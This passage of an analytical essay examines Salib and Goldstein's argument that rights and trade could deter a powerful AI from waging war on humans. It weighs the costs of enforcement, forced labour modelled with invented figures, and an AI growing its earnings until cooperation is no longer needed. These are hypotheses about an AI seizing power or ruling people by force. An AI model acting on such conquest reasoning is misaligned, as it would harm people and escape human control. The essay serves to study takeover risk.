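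The costs of ruling by force would widen this range, though Salib and Goldstein don't include them in the example. Suppose the AI again has an even chance of winning, but would then have to spend a quarter of what was left on controlling people. It would expect only 30 percent from war, so humans could offer it much less and still keep the peace. If loyal machines cut that share to a twentieth, it would expect 38 percent. The expense of controlling people can therefore help deter conquest, and machines that reduce the expense weaken that deterrent.

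Salib and Goldstein accept that none of this would restrain an arbitrarily powerful AI. If it were 99 percent certain to win a war that destroyed only 1 percent of resources, it would expect to gain about 98 percent of them by fighting, so it would accept peace only if humans kept 1 or 2 percent at most. An AI that could do everything itself without limit would also have nothing to gain from trade. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point, partly because losing humans could destroy their own resources, as retreating armies burn crops.

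The main obstacles may lie elsewhere. In his other paper, Goldstein argues that the usual causes of war, misjudged strength and promises that neither side can trust, are especially likely between humans and AI because AI systems' abilities are hard to measure. A range of divisions that both sides would accept is little use if they disagree about who would win. Even in Salib and Goldstein's favourable case, war is as stable an outcome as peace if both sides expect it, so each has to trust that the other has chosen peace.

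Trade could also make the AI stronger. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI might use its earnings to grow until it no longer needed to cooperate, and they suggest making its rights conditional on its not doing so. They still think rights would reduce the danger on balance, because without them a moderately powerful AI would attack anyway. That conclusion depends on whether owners and AI systems are now in a conflict where each does best to strike first, as in their model.

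Comparing trade only with a war that kills the AI's potential trading partners leaves out forced labour. An AI that won could force people to work for it, as Leopold did in the Congo, and lose only the difference between free and forced labour. Suppose that people's work is worth 100 to the AI and that it pays them 60, so it keeps 40. Under force, they might produce only 50. If human guards cost 30, the AI keeps 20 and does better by trading. If machine guards cost 5, it keeps 45 and does better by force. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the AI's choice could depend on how much enforcement costs.

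Machines would not prevent the fall in output. A frightened technician will do what a camera can check, but he may keep quiet about a fault he could be blamed for, or about a better way of doing the job. People who hide their politics from a ruler tend to hide other things that could get them into trouble. An AI that wanted inventions, careful repairs or honest reports from people would lose some of them by ruling through fear, however well it controlled its guards.

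How much that loss would matter depends on which resource the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that is short of computing power. It pays humans to look after its servers, even though it could do the work better itself, because people don't need computer chips to live. An AI short of energy would instead compete with people, who need energy to survive and use more of it than the AI would for the same work. Such an AI would lose very little output by treating people badly. It would also have little reason to rule them, because it would do better without any subjects.
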